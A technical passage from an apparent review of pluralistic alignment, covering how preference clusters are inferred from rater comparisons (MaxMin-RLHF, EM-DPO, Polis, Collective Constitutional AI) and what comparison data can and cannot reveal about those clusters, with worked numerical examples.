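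The difference matters less as the number of comparisons grows. Each further set of three choices like these multiplies the odds in favour of cluster 2 by 2.4. The probability that the rater belongs to cluster 2 is 78 per cent after nine comparisons and more than 99.9 per cent after 30. But this calculation treats the comparisons as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the assignment when pairs overlap, as the six pairs formed from four scores in PRISM do.

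Hard assignment can also create a disagreement where none exists. Suppose that every rater is indifferent between long and short answers and chooses at random in three comparisons. Half of them will choose the long answer at least twice. Hard assignment can settle on this split, with one cluster that chooses long answers 75 per cent of the time and another that chooses them 25 per cent. Every rater is then in the better-fitting cluster, so further rounds change nothing. If soft assignment starts from the same figures, one round moves them to 68 and 32 per cent, and later rounds keep moving them towards 50.

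### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues combined hard EM with the max-min rule in an early method for training a language model on inferred clusters. They begin with a proof that a single reward model fails minorities. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons reproduces the share-weighted average of the clusters' preferences. They show that its distance from the reward that would suit cluster u is at least

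ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D,

where η(u) is the cluster's share, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other clusters, and D limits the size of the features that describe a response. The bound rises as the cluster gets smaller.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this and a related bound on the trained policy an impossibility result. That is a strong name, because no single policy can give every cluster its ideal when clusters prefer incompatible answers. This includes the policy that max-min produces, which only changes how the loss is divided among the clusters.

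Their method fits one reward model per cluster and then trains the policy in a loop. At each step, it calculates the average reward each cluster gets from the current policy, finds the cluster with the lowest average, and updates the policy to increase that cluster's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews for two artificial groups. The majority group, which made up 80 per cent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Both groups were easy to satisfy at once because each was indifferent to what the other cared about.

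The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the raters, following written descriptions of two groups with different preferences. Each of three datasets had 60 raters for training, 30 from each group, and EM with two clusters assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds.

To show how a single reward model affects a minority, Chakraborty and colleagues changed the ratio of the two groups in one of the datasets. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. At ten to one, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The overall accuracy they report falls from 69 to 57 per cent, but this is the simple average of the two groups. Weighted by group size, it stays at 69 per cent. Whether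 the reward model became less accurate overall therefore depends on whether the groups are weighted equally or by their share of the population.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives two win rates, in per cent, the first under the first group's preferences and the second under the second group's. When the ratio is ten to one, the second group is the minority.

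| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min over two clusters | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min beats the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 points for the second group. But the clusters came from data with equal numbers of both groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Against it, max-min gains 0.8 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are therefore weak evidence that max-min does better than balancing the data, although a developer without group labels wouldn't know how to balance it.

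### Regret in place of reward

These experiments don't reveal that max-min's choice depends on the zero point of each cluster's inferred reward, which comparisons can't determine, as with the constant C₀ in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Suppose response A is worth 3 to cluster 1 and 0 to cluster 2, while B is worth 1 to both. Max-min always chooses B, because any use of A leaves cluster 2 with less than 1. Adding 5 to both of cluster 2's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but cluster 1 is now the worst off under every policy, so max-min always chooses A.

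*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024; published at AISTATS 2026) avoids this by using regret, the reward a cluster loses because the model follows a shared policy rather than the cluster's own best one. In the example, if p is the probability of A and there is no KL penalty, cluster 1's regret is 2(1 − p) and cluster 2's is p. The larger of the two regrets is minimised at p = 2/3, and adding a constant to either cluster's rewards doesn't change this.

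Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, and under Bradley-Terry that scale depends on how consistently a cluster's members choose. Cluster 1's reward difference of 2 means its members choose A 88 per cent of the time. If they chose it 98 per cent of the time, the difference would be 3.9, and the probability the rule assigns to A would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. A cluster therefore gains influence when its members agree more or make fewer careless mistakes, even if they care no more about the answer. Like max-min, the rule does not weight clusters by size.

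The clustering algorithm, EM-DPO, uses soft assignment and trains a policy for each cluster without a reward model. As in ordinary DPO, each policy implies a probability for every choice a rater made. The expectation step uses these probabilities to compute γᵢₖ, and the maximisation step runs DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighted by γᵢₖ. The same formula works when raters choose the best of three or more responses.

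Chidambaram and colleagues describe the algorithm as starting from K identical copies of the initial model. That alone wouldn't work, because identical policies fit every rater equally well, so each rater would get the same γ for every cluster and the copies would all learn the same thing. In practice, they start from groups found by k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to this starting point.

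A second algorithm combines the clusters' policies into one by minimising the largest positive regret plus a KL penalty. Chidambaram and colleagues rewrite this problem as a game like the one Ramesh and colleagues used for demographic groups, with regret in place of loss and a weight wₖ for each cluster. If a cluster is evenly split between two responses, its regret is zero under every policy, so it can't stall training as a divided group can when the rule uses loss.

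The version that Chidambaram and colleagues tested is an approximation. In each round, it gives rater i a weight of

(sum of wₖγᵢₖ over all clusters),

runs DPO with these weights on a few batches of comparisons, recalculates the regrets, and raises wₖ for clusters with high regret. The cluster weights start out equal, which gives every rater a weight of 1/K. Equal cluster weights here amount to population-share weights, because a large cluster supplies more comparisons. The method therefore begins as ordinary DPO on pooled data and departs from it only as regrets differ. With the paper's step size of 0.01 and 20 rounds, a cluster whose regret stayed 3 units above the others' would end up with at most 1.8 times their weight.

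Another version trains no further model and looks for the best random mixture of the K policies. One player chooses the mixture and the other chooses which cluster's regret counts, so the problem reduces to a small table of numbers that a standard algorithm can solve quickly. But the developer has to keep K language models running to use the result.

For their main test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They drew each answer at random from the real distribution of answers in the rater's country. This preserves within-country disagreement, which Ramesh and colleagues removed. The algorithm fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B without access to the country labels.

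For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues took the EM-DPO cluster policy that fitted it best. Averaged over the four countries, these policies predicted 73.5 per cent of choices, compared with 74.0 per cent for models trained with the true country labels and 73.0 per cent for a single model trained on everyone. Even the correct labels improved accuracy by only one point. EM-DPO had a larger advantage in reward margin, a measure of how strongly a policy favours the chosen response, and on this measure it beat the models trained on true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found structure within countries. Since its predictions were no more accurate, it may also have learned to be more confident.

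A second test used three invented personalities, with one choice per rater. The next table gives the largest regret of any cluster in each test.

| Method | Survey answers | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the clusters' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, min-max regret lowered the worst regret among the inferred clusters by 46 per cent on the survey answers and by 17 per cent on the personalities. The personality test had four clusters for three personalities. EM-DPO's own policies also define each cluster's preferences. If the algorithm groups the raters wrongly, a low regret shows that the policy is fair to groups that don't match real differences between people.

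### Grouping raters by agreement

A simpler approach groups raters who often give the same label, without a preference model. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Beyond Majority Voting* to train classifiers that detect sentiment, emotion or hate speech.

For each pair of raters, they take the texts that both labelled and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

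κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters who agree on 80 per cent of texts, when chance would give 50 per cent, have a kappa of 0.6. For tasks that allow several labels per text, Belay and colleagues measure the overlap between the two raters' sets of labels. They define the distance between two raters as one minus their agreement score, then use k-means to group raters who are close together. They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of raters who labelled any one text, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties.

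A majority vote inside each cluster gives the cluster's label for a text. Belay and colleagues train a model to predict each cluster's labels, then take a majority vote across the clusters. Every cluster has one vote regardless of size, as in an indirect election. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, 11 raters form clusters of three, three and five. If all 11 labelled the same text, four people could determine the result, two in each of the small clusters.

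Belay and colleagues assembled 40 datasets in 18 languages. In most of them, the same few people labelled every text, so each person was already a cluster. Only 15 datasets needed clustering. On 11 of these, voting among cluster models gave a better macro F1 score than voting among models of individual raters, and on 11 it beat a single model trained on the majority label. Clustering helps when some raters label far fewer texts than others. One Nigerian Pidgin rater labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676, too few to train a good model for that person alone.

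Some of the largest gains probably reflect failed baselines. On Nigerian Pidgin, voting among the clusters scored 51.4, compared with 23.5 for the majority-label model. About 55 per cent of the Pidgin texts are negative, and a model that labelled every text negative would score 23.7. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as a model that always gave the most common label.

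The scoring also can't show whether clustering achieves its stated aim of preserving minority views. Belay and colleagues compare every prediction with the majority label of the original raters, so a model that captured a minority's view perfectly would lose points wherever that view differed from the majority's. They propose soft labels, which record how opinion divides, for future evaluations.

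Agreement-based clustering takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it requires raters to label the same items, which PRISM's participants rarely did. EM does not need this overlap because a reward model can capture two people's shared preference for short answers even if they never saw the same answer.

### Shared values, different priorities

Clusters can also share part of their preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people broadly agree on what values such as safety and comfort mean, but differ in how much each one matters. Its method learns one reward for each value, shared by all clusters, and a separate set of weights for each cluster. For a self-driving car, one cluster might weight achievement, safety and comfort at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and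 another at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

This requires more from raters. They compare two sequences of actions several times, once for each value and once for their overall preference. The algorithm uses hard EM and sets the number of clusters itself, up to a maximum, by minimising

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

Representativeness is the average share of a rater's comparisons that their assigned cluster predicts correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The formula therefore gives higher scores to clusters that fit their members and differ from one another. During training, the algorithm also collects simulated raters' judgements of the current policies' behaviour, because preferences learned from old examples may not extend to new situations.

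Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, a fire, 15 artificial agents balanced professionalism against saving lives at all costs. They had five different sets of weights between them. The method found four clusters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, and predicted 97 per cent of the agents' overall preferences. A version that used only the initial data found two clusters and predicted 92 per cent. In the car environment, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights, and four to six clusters were enough to predict 91 per cent of preferences.

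Weights on named values make clusters easier to interpret, since a developer can see, for example, that one cluster puts safety first. But the method assumes that people mean the same thing by each value, which is doubtful in politics, where two people who value fairness may disagree about what is fair. The method also returns a separate policy for each cluster, with no rule for combining them. Some clusters with different weights led to the same policy, so it wouldn't matter how a rule divided influence between them.

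### Polis

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, has used inferred clusters with real people on a large scale. Participants write short comments about a policy question and vote on one another's comments by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The software fills in the missing votes with estimates and uses principal component analysis to place each participant on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the map into opinion groups with k-means. In one description, the software leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, tries between two and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the best-separated groups.

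The software then looks for comments that every group supports. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes how. For each group, it estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member agrees with a comment:

p = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2).

The added numbers put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it to zero or one. The comment's score is the product of the groups' probabilities.

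Polis's ranking closely resembles Nash bargaining with one equally weighted player per cluster, if a cluster's utility is its agreement rate and its fallback utility is zero. But Polis ranks existing comments, while Nash bargaining can also choose a random mixture of options. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, usually starts with predefined groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and follows the max-min rule by scoring each comment by its lowest approval rate in any group.

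Suppose Polis divides 1,000 participants into groups of 800 and 200. The next table shows the scores of three comments, leaving out the small correction to p. The column "After a split" shows the product if the software splits the smaller group in half and both halves have the same agreement rates as the original group.

| Comment | Agreement in each group | Overall agreement | Product | After a split | Minimum |
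|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 55% | 87% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 70% / 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 100% / 20% | 84% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Comment 3 comes second in a simple vote but last under the product, because most of the smaller group rejects it. The split moves comment 2 ahead of comment 1, although nobody has changed a vote, because the product now counts the smaller group's opinion twice, as equal-weight Nash bargaining does with copies of a party. The split doesn't change the minimum.

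The clusters also influence which data Polis collects. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the software is more likely to show comments that are new, could produce consensus or help to locate people on the map. *Polis*, by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describes the same adaptive ordering. This makes good use of participants' limited attention, but an early division on the map can lead the software to show more comments about that division and fewer about others.

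The groups depend heavily on how the software estimates missing votes, because most votes are missing. In the largest conversation that the Computational Democracy Project reports, more than 33,000 people in Germany cast nearly 2 million votes on 1,000 comments. That is about 60 votes per person, which leaves about 94 per cent of the vote table empty. In *Opinion Group*, the project accepts that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups.

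### A constitution chosen across clusters

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to select principles for a language model. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans wrote more than 1,100 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast about 38,000 votes on them. Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements.

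Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then turned the remaining statements with high group-informed consensus into a constitution. A constitution is a list of written principles that a model uses during training to revise its answers and to choose the better of two answers. About half of the new constitution's content overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself.

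Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models. The one trained on the publicly sourced constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, a test for stereotypes in answers to questions. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless.

The comparison doesn't show how much the clusters contributed to this result. The constitutions differed in who wrote the principles as well as in how the researchers selected them, and there was no third model with principles chosen by overall agreement alone. Because the two groups mostly agreed, choosing principles that way might have produced a similar list.

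Clusters had the most effect on statements that divided the groups. The final list omitted a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Each group could in effect block what the other wanted most. A constitution chosen this way is more acceptable to both groups, but it gives the model no guidance from the public on the questions that divide them. The clusters had no part in training, where the same principles applied to everyone and no group had its own reward.

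### Clusters compared with labels

Clusters can represent disagreements that no survey of raters would have asked about. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that cultural, political and geographical influences on preferences are hard to list in advance. A country-based rule overlooks the 15 per cent of raters who use screen readers and dislike tables, but they could form a cluster if enough comparisons involve tables. The developer also doesn't need to collect sensitive information about religion or ethnicity. Because members of a cluster have similar preferences, averaging them usually hides less disagreement than averaging over a demographic group.

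That advantage is greatest on the subjects that dominate the data. Suppose that 40 of a rater's comparisons concern layout and two concern politics. The rater follows one cluster's taste in layout 30 times out of 40, and such choices have a probability of 75 per cent in that cluster and 25 per cent in the other. The layout comparisons multiply the odds of belonging to the first cluster by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the two political choices fit the other cluster far better, at 95 per cent against 5, they divide the odds by only 361. The rater is placed in a cluster that shares their taste in layout, and its average political opinion replaces their own. A separate problem is that the data may not reveal the real clusters at all.

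Clusters also lack much of what makes a demographic group a credible party. Members of a religious minority know that they belong to it, and organisations can speak for them and complain if a model treats them badly. People assigned to an inferred cluster didn't choose to join it and don't know who the other members are, and no one can say on their behalf that its reward model misrepresents their preferences. With soft assignment, a rater may belong 62.5 per cent to one cluster and 37.5 per cent to another, so it isn't clear who would be entitled to object. Retraining with new data can move people between clusters or remove a cluster, which makes it hard to check whether a model's treatment of a group has improved.

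Polis partly avoids this by showing participants the result. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, people can see which group they align with and read the comments that represent the others. They may recognise themselves in their group or decide that it misrepresents their views. A developer could similarly show raters a few responses that their cluster is supposed to prefer, and let them leave the cluster if they disagree. None of the four training methods above includes such a step.

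## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about clusters

Suppose response A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with response B, and each comparison comes from a different rater. There may be two clusters, with 60 per cent of raters always choosing A and 40 per cent always choosing B. Or there may be a single cluster whose members each choose A 60 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict the same data, so adding more raters wouldn't help a developer decide between them.

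Clusters are identifiable if only one set of clusters and cluster preferences could have produced the distribution of the data. NLHF doesn't need identifiable clusters, because it uses only the pooled win rate. Max-min needs them when clusters are the parties, because it gives A a probability of 0.50 if there are two clusters and 1 if there is only one.

### Two populations with the same kernel

The problem can also arise with more responses and perfectly consistent raters. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and two possible populations. In the middle-B population, half of the raters rank A over B over C, and the other half rank C over B over A. In the middle-C population, half rank A over C over B, and the other half rank B over C over A. Each population combines a ranking with its reverse, so the raters split evenly on every pair of responses.

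| | Middle-B population | Middle-C population |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in every pair | 50% | 50% |
| NLHF policy with a KL penalty | the reference policy | the reference policy |
| Max-min policy over clusters | always B | always C |
| Raters' favourite response | A for half, C for half | A for half, B for half |
| Raters for whom B beats exactly one rival | 100% | 0% |

In the max-min row, a rater's utility is 1 for their favourite response, 0.7 for their second choice and 0 for their last. In the middle-B population, always answering B gives both clusters 0.7, while an even mixture of A and C gives them only 0.5. In the middle-C population, C is the better answer for the same reason. A developer who mistakes the middle-C population for the middle-B one and always answers B gives one cluster its favourite response and the other its least favourite.

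Rankings can't confirm the assumption that a second choice is worth 0.7. If it were worth 0.4, max-min would instead mix the two extreme responses, which are A and C in the middle-B population and A and B in the middle-C population. The two populations would still need different policies.

Two linked comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these populations apart. Suppose every rater compares A with B and then B with C, and the developer records that both answers came from the same person. Each rater in the middle-B population picks B exactly once, while each rater in the middle-C population picks B both times or not at all. Without the link, the developer sees only an even split on each pair in both populations.

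The choice of pairs matters too. Comparing A with B and A with C wouldn't tell the two populations apart, because in both, half of the raters rank A above B and C and the other half rank it below them.

If different raters answer different combinations of pairs, two comparisons per rater are enough to determine how common each ranking of three responses is. For example, the share of raters who rank A over B over C is the share who choose both A over B and B over C. Two comparisons are not enough for four responses, which have 24 rankings and therefore 23 unknown shares. They supply at most 21 independent numbers, consisting of 6 win rates and one joint rate for each of the 15 ways to combine two pairs. Determining how common each ranking of four or more responses is from two comparisons per rater therefore requires assumptions about how a rater's preferences are related.

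### One comparison per rater

Chidambaram and colleagues, whose EM-DPO algorithm infers clusters, prove a general version of this failure. They assume that a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with a vector of weights β that can differ between raters. If half of the raters have weights β and the other half have −β, the two groups prefer the first response in any pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities σ(z) and σ(−z), where z is the difference in reward under β. These probabilities average to one half for any β, so the data would look the same if every weight were twice as large or if the groups disagreed about different features.

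The lemma covers one comparison per rater, but the abstract by Chidambaram and colleagues claims more broadly that binary comparisons are insufficient with finite data from each user. The paper's subtitle also refers to the "necessity" of ternary preferences, which are choices among three responses. The broader claim is too strong, because two linked binary comparisons can distinguish the middle-B and middle-C populations. Even asking each rater the same question twice can defeat the lemma's counterexample. A rater from either of two opposite camps, each with a reward difference of 2, gives the same answer both times with a probability of 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an indifferent rater.

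Anonymous comparisons can also fail to reveal which response has the higher average reward. Suppose a quarter of raters prefer A by 6 points and the rest prefer B by 0.69 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins half of the comparisons, although its average reward is about 1 point higher. If every rater's preference were reversed, A would still win half of the comparisons, but B would have the higher average reward by the same amount.

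*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the raters. The theorem applies whenever there are at least two responses, two types of rater and a continuous link between rewards and choice probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because the link is curved. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with reward differences, average win rates would reveal average rewards.

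*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Utilities must be linear in known features, and every rater's weight vector must have length one, so nobody has stronger preferences overall than anyone else. The developer must also be able to find two responses that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space. These assumptions rule out the example above, where a quarter of the raters have much stronger preferences and there are only two responses to compare, so the result doesn't contradict it.

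The result is easiest to explain when the comparisons are random. Let q be the difference between two responses' features, and let s be +1 if the rater chooses the first response and −1 otherwise. If the developer draws q evenly from all directions, the average of s · q is proportional to the rater's weights. Averaging over raters gives the population's mean weights. These are enough to calculate any response's average utility but not to measure inequality, because two equal-sized camps with opposite weights have a mean of zero whatever they disagree about.

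Some apparent disagreement comes from people who have no preference but have to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper, separate this from lasting disagreement and from ordinary inconsistency. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define three quantities for each question:

- μ is the average answer over all raters.
- τ is the variance between raters in their average answers, a measure of lasting disagreement.
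- α is the share of answers for which the rater had no strict preference.

Anonymous forced choices reveal μ but only limit the other two:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. With a 60 to 40 split, μ is 0.2, so α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The raters could be two camps with firm, opposing preferences, one inconsistent cluster, or a crowd in which four fifths have no preference and the rest all choose A. A developer would probably want to personalise the model in the first case, average out the noise in the second and ask a better question in the third.

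### What pooled training learns instead

A developer can still fit one reward model to the pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's cluster or mood. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, as in the five-person colour example. A response's Borda count here is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

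The proof is short. Raising a response's reward improves the fit as long as the model predicts fewer wins than the response actually gets. At the best fit, the predicted and actual averages therefore match:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y, z) over z.

The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a solution exists and doesn't change the ranking.) Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

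In the middle-B and middle-C populations, all three responses have the same Borda count. Pooled training gives them equal rewards, so it doesn't favour the compromise response in either case.

When responses do have different Borda counts, the ranking can depend on which pairs the developer collected. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO also follows the Borda count, and give an example with two equally common types of rater. The first type's rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the second type's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5. If the third response makes up 2 per cent of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, DPO favours the second response. At 4 per cent, it favours the first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Collecting more data from the same source wouldn't correct the ranking.

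To find out how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for each political group from real answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, or 20 per cent, and the top option for 136. The comparisons were hypothetical, since they came from the estimated rewards.

Pooled training can also favour a response that no type of rater strongly wants, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". In their example, one type of rater loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones. Max-min would also choose medium summaries, because they are the only ones the third type values, so DPO's choice is a failure if the goal is to maximise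 average reward, but not if the goal is max-min.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The estimated scores were most uncertain where the two goals conflicted. This uncertainty helps identify disputed responses, but it can't reconstruct the clusters, because any method that receives only anonymous pairs gives the same output for the middle-B and middle-C populations.

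### Linking a rater's answers

The easiest remedy is to keep a pseudonymous identifier for each rater. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't include one, even though each rater may have answered many questions. Recording an identifier takes raters no extra time, but it lets anyone with the data build a profile of a person's opinions, which may be sensitive.

Ge and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, two linked comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. In the random comparisons above, multiplying a rater's two answers gives an estimate that depends on the products of the rater's weights. Opposite camps no longer cancel out, because reversing every weight leaves these products unchanged. The number of raters needed grows polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required, so it could still be very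 large for a language model with thousands of features.

Some rules don't need the whole distribution. Ge and colleagues define risk-adjusted welfare as the average utility minus α times the standard deviation across raters, where α is a chosen constant unrelated to the share of missing preferences. Suppose one response gives every rater a utility of 2, and another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but with α = 0.5 the scores are 2 and 1.5. The developer can calculate risk-adjusted welfare from the mean and variance of the raters' weights, without dividing raters into clusters. Ge and colleagues also use further moments, which are averages of higher powers of the weights, to approximate the Nash product.

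Asking a rater the same question twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(how often two raters disagree) − (how often a rater disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2.

When raters split 60 to 40 on a comparison, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48 per cent of the time. Repeating the comparison shows how often raters contradict their own earlier answers. If the split comes from two clusters with firm preferences, nobody contradicts themselves, so the gap between the two rates is 48 percentage points. The gap is zero if there is only one cluster and its raters are inconsistent, because they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

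Repeating the same question wouldn't separate the middle-B and middle-C populations. In both, every pair splits the raters into two equal halves that never change their answers, so τ is 1 for every question. Finding out which opinions go together requires linking each rater's answers to different questions, because repeats only show that lasting disagreement exists.

Repeating questions also relies on the second answer being independent of the first once the rater's preferences are known. A rater who remembers the first answer and wants to look consistent will repeat it, which makes noise look like a stable preference. Spacing out the questions should help, but tastes may change in the meantime. Saravanan and colleagues add that lasting disagreement need not be about values. Two raters may consistently give different answers because they understood the instructions differently, and a clustering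 algorithm would treat them as parties with opposed interests.

The number of repeated comparisons a developer needs depends on the goal. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies the ranking of models by average utility. It assumes no connection between one person's preferences and another's, or between a person's preferences on different tasks. The number of repeats per person and task must grow with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer wants to detect. For a simple method that averages constrained maximum-likelihood estimates, the required number grows with 1/Δ².

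One of their better methods estimates each person's utility difference from the number of wins, W, in d repeats. With the Bradley-Terry scale set to 1, the estimate is

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

The usual estimate, log(W / (d − W)), is infinite when one side wins every comparison, but this one is always finite. If the true difference is 1, this estimate averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten. Individual estimates are still noisy, but averaging over many people removes the noise and leaves little bias.

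Ge and colleagues need only two comparisons because they assume linear utilities, which let an answer about one pair of responses inform the estimates for others. Aiyer and Shao don't assume this, so they have to estimate each person's preference on each task from repeats of that task. This would be hard on existing platforms. The January 2024 dataset they cite from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user across all tasks, whereas Aiyer and Shao need several per user on the same task.

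Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct DPO, not to find clusters. They train a model to predict two answers from the same person, and use it to estimate how much reward differences vary between raters. The estimate is approximate and works best when the differences are small. For two camps with reward differences of 2 and −2, it gives a variance of 2.3, but the true value is 4. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward, but the correction still moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average.

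Even when every rater's type is known, much of the comparison data may be unusable. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when each type judges every pair and there are more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the policy with the highest average reward must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. If four types each chose at random, only one pair in eight would be usable. The theorem applies to losses that train the policy directly from choices, so a developer can still use the other pairs by fitting a reward model for each type and averaging their rewards, though this requires training and storing more models.

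They also prove that comparisons determine a rule's ranking of responses only if the rule is a weighted sum of the types' rewards, possibly plus a constant. This excludes max-min and the Nash product of rewards, which depend on the zero point of each type's rewards. But the theorem covers only rules that score each response from its own rewards alone, so it doesn't exclude min-max regret.

### Choosing among three responses

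Choices among three responses can reveal preference clusters without rater identifiers. Suppose raters see a formal, a neutral and a casual answer. If everyone is indifferent, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half of the raters prefer formality by 2 points per step and the other half prefer casualness by the same amount, only 12 per cent choose the neutral answer. Every pairwise comparison would split evenly in both cases.

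Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem proved by Fox and others in 2012 to show when this works in general. One choice from each of infinitely many raters identifies the full distribution of weights β under four conditions:

- Each rater chooses from at least three responses.
- The distribution of β doesn't have very heavy tails. Formally, its moments must be finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, which limits how fast they grow. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
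- The responses' features vary in every direction, over a range that includes zero.
- The prompts and responses a rater sees are independent of the rater's preferences.

The last condition fails when raters write their own prompts, as they did in PRISM. If people who like formal answers ask more legal questions, an algorithm may not be able to tell whether the preference for formality comes from the people or from the type of question. PRISM's linked scores still contain much more information about clusters than anonymous pairs do, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the clusters are identifiable.

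Varied features are just as important. If every rater chooses from the same three responses and the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, one cluster with those probabilities fits the data perfectly, and so do many combinations of two clusters. Even full rankings of one set of three responses may not be enough to identify the clusters. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, a rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks from the remaining responses in the same way. The next table shows two mixtures of Plackett-Luce clusters in which every cluster is indifferent between B and C.

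| | Share of raters | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1, cluster 1 | 1/2 | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| Mixture 1, cluster 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Mixture 1, everyone | | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Mixture 2, cluster 1 | 5/7 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Mixture 2, cluster 2 | 2/7 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Mixture 2, everyone | | 35% | 30% | 35% |

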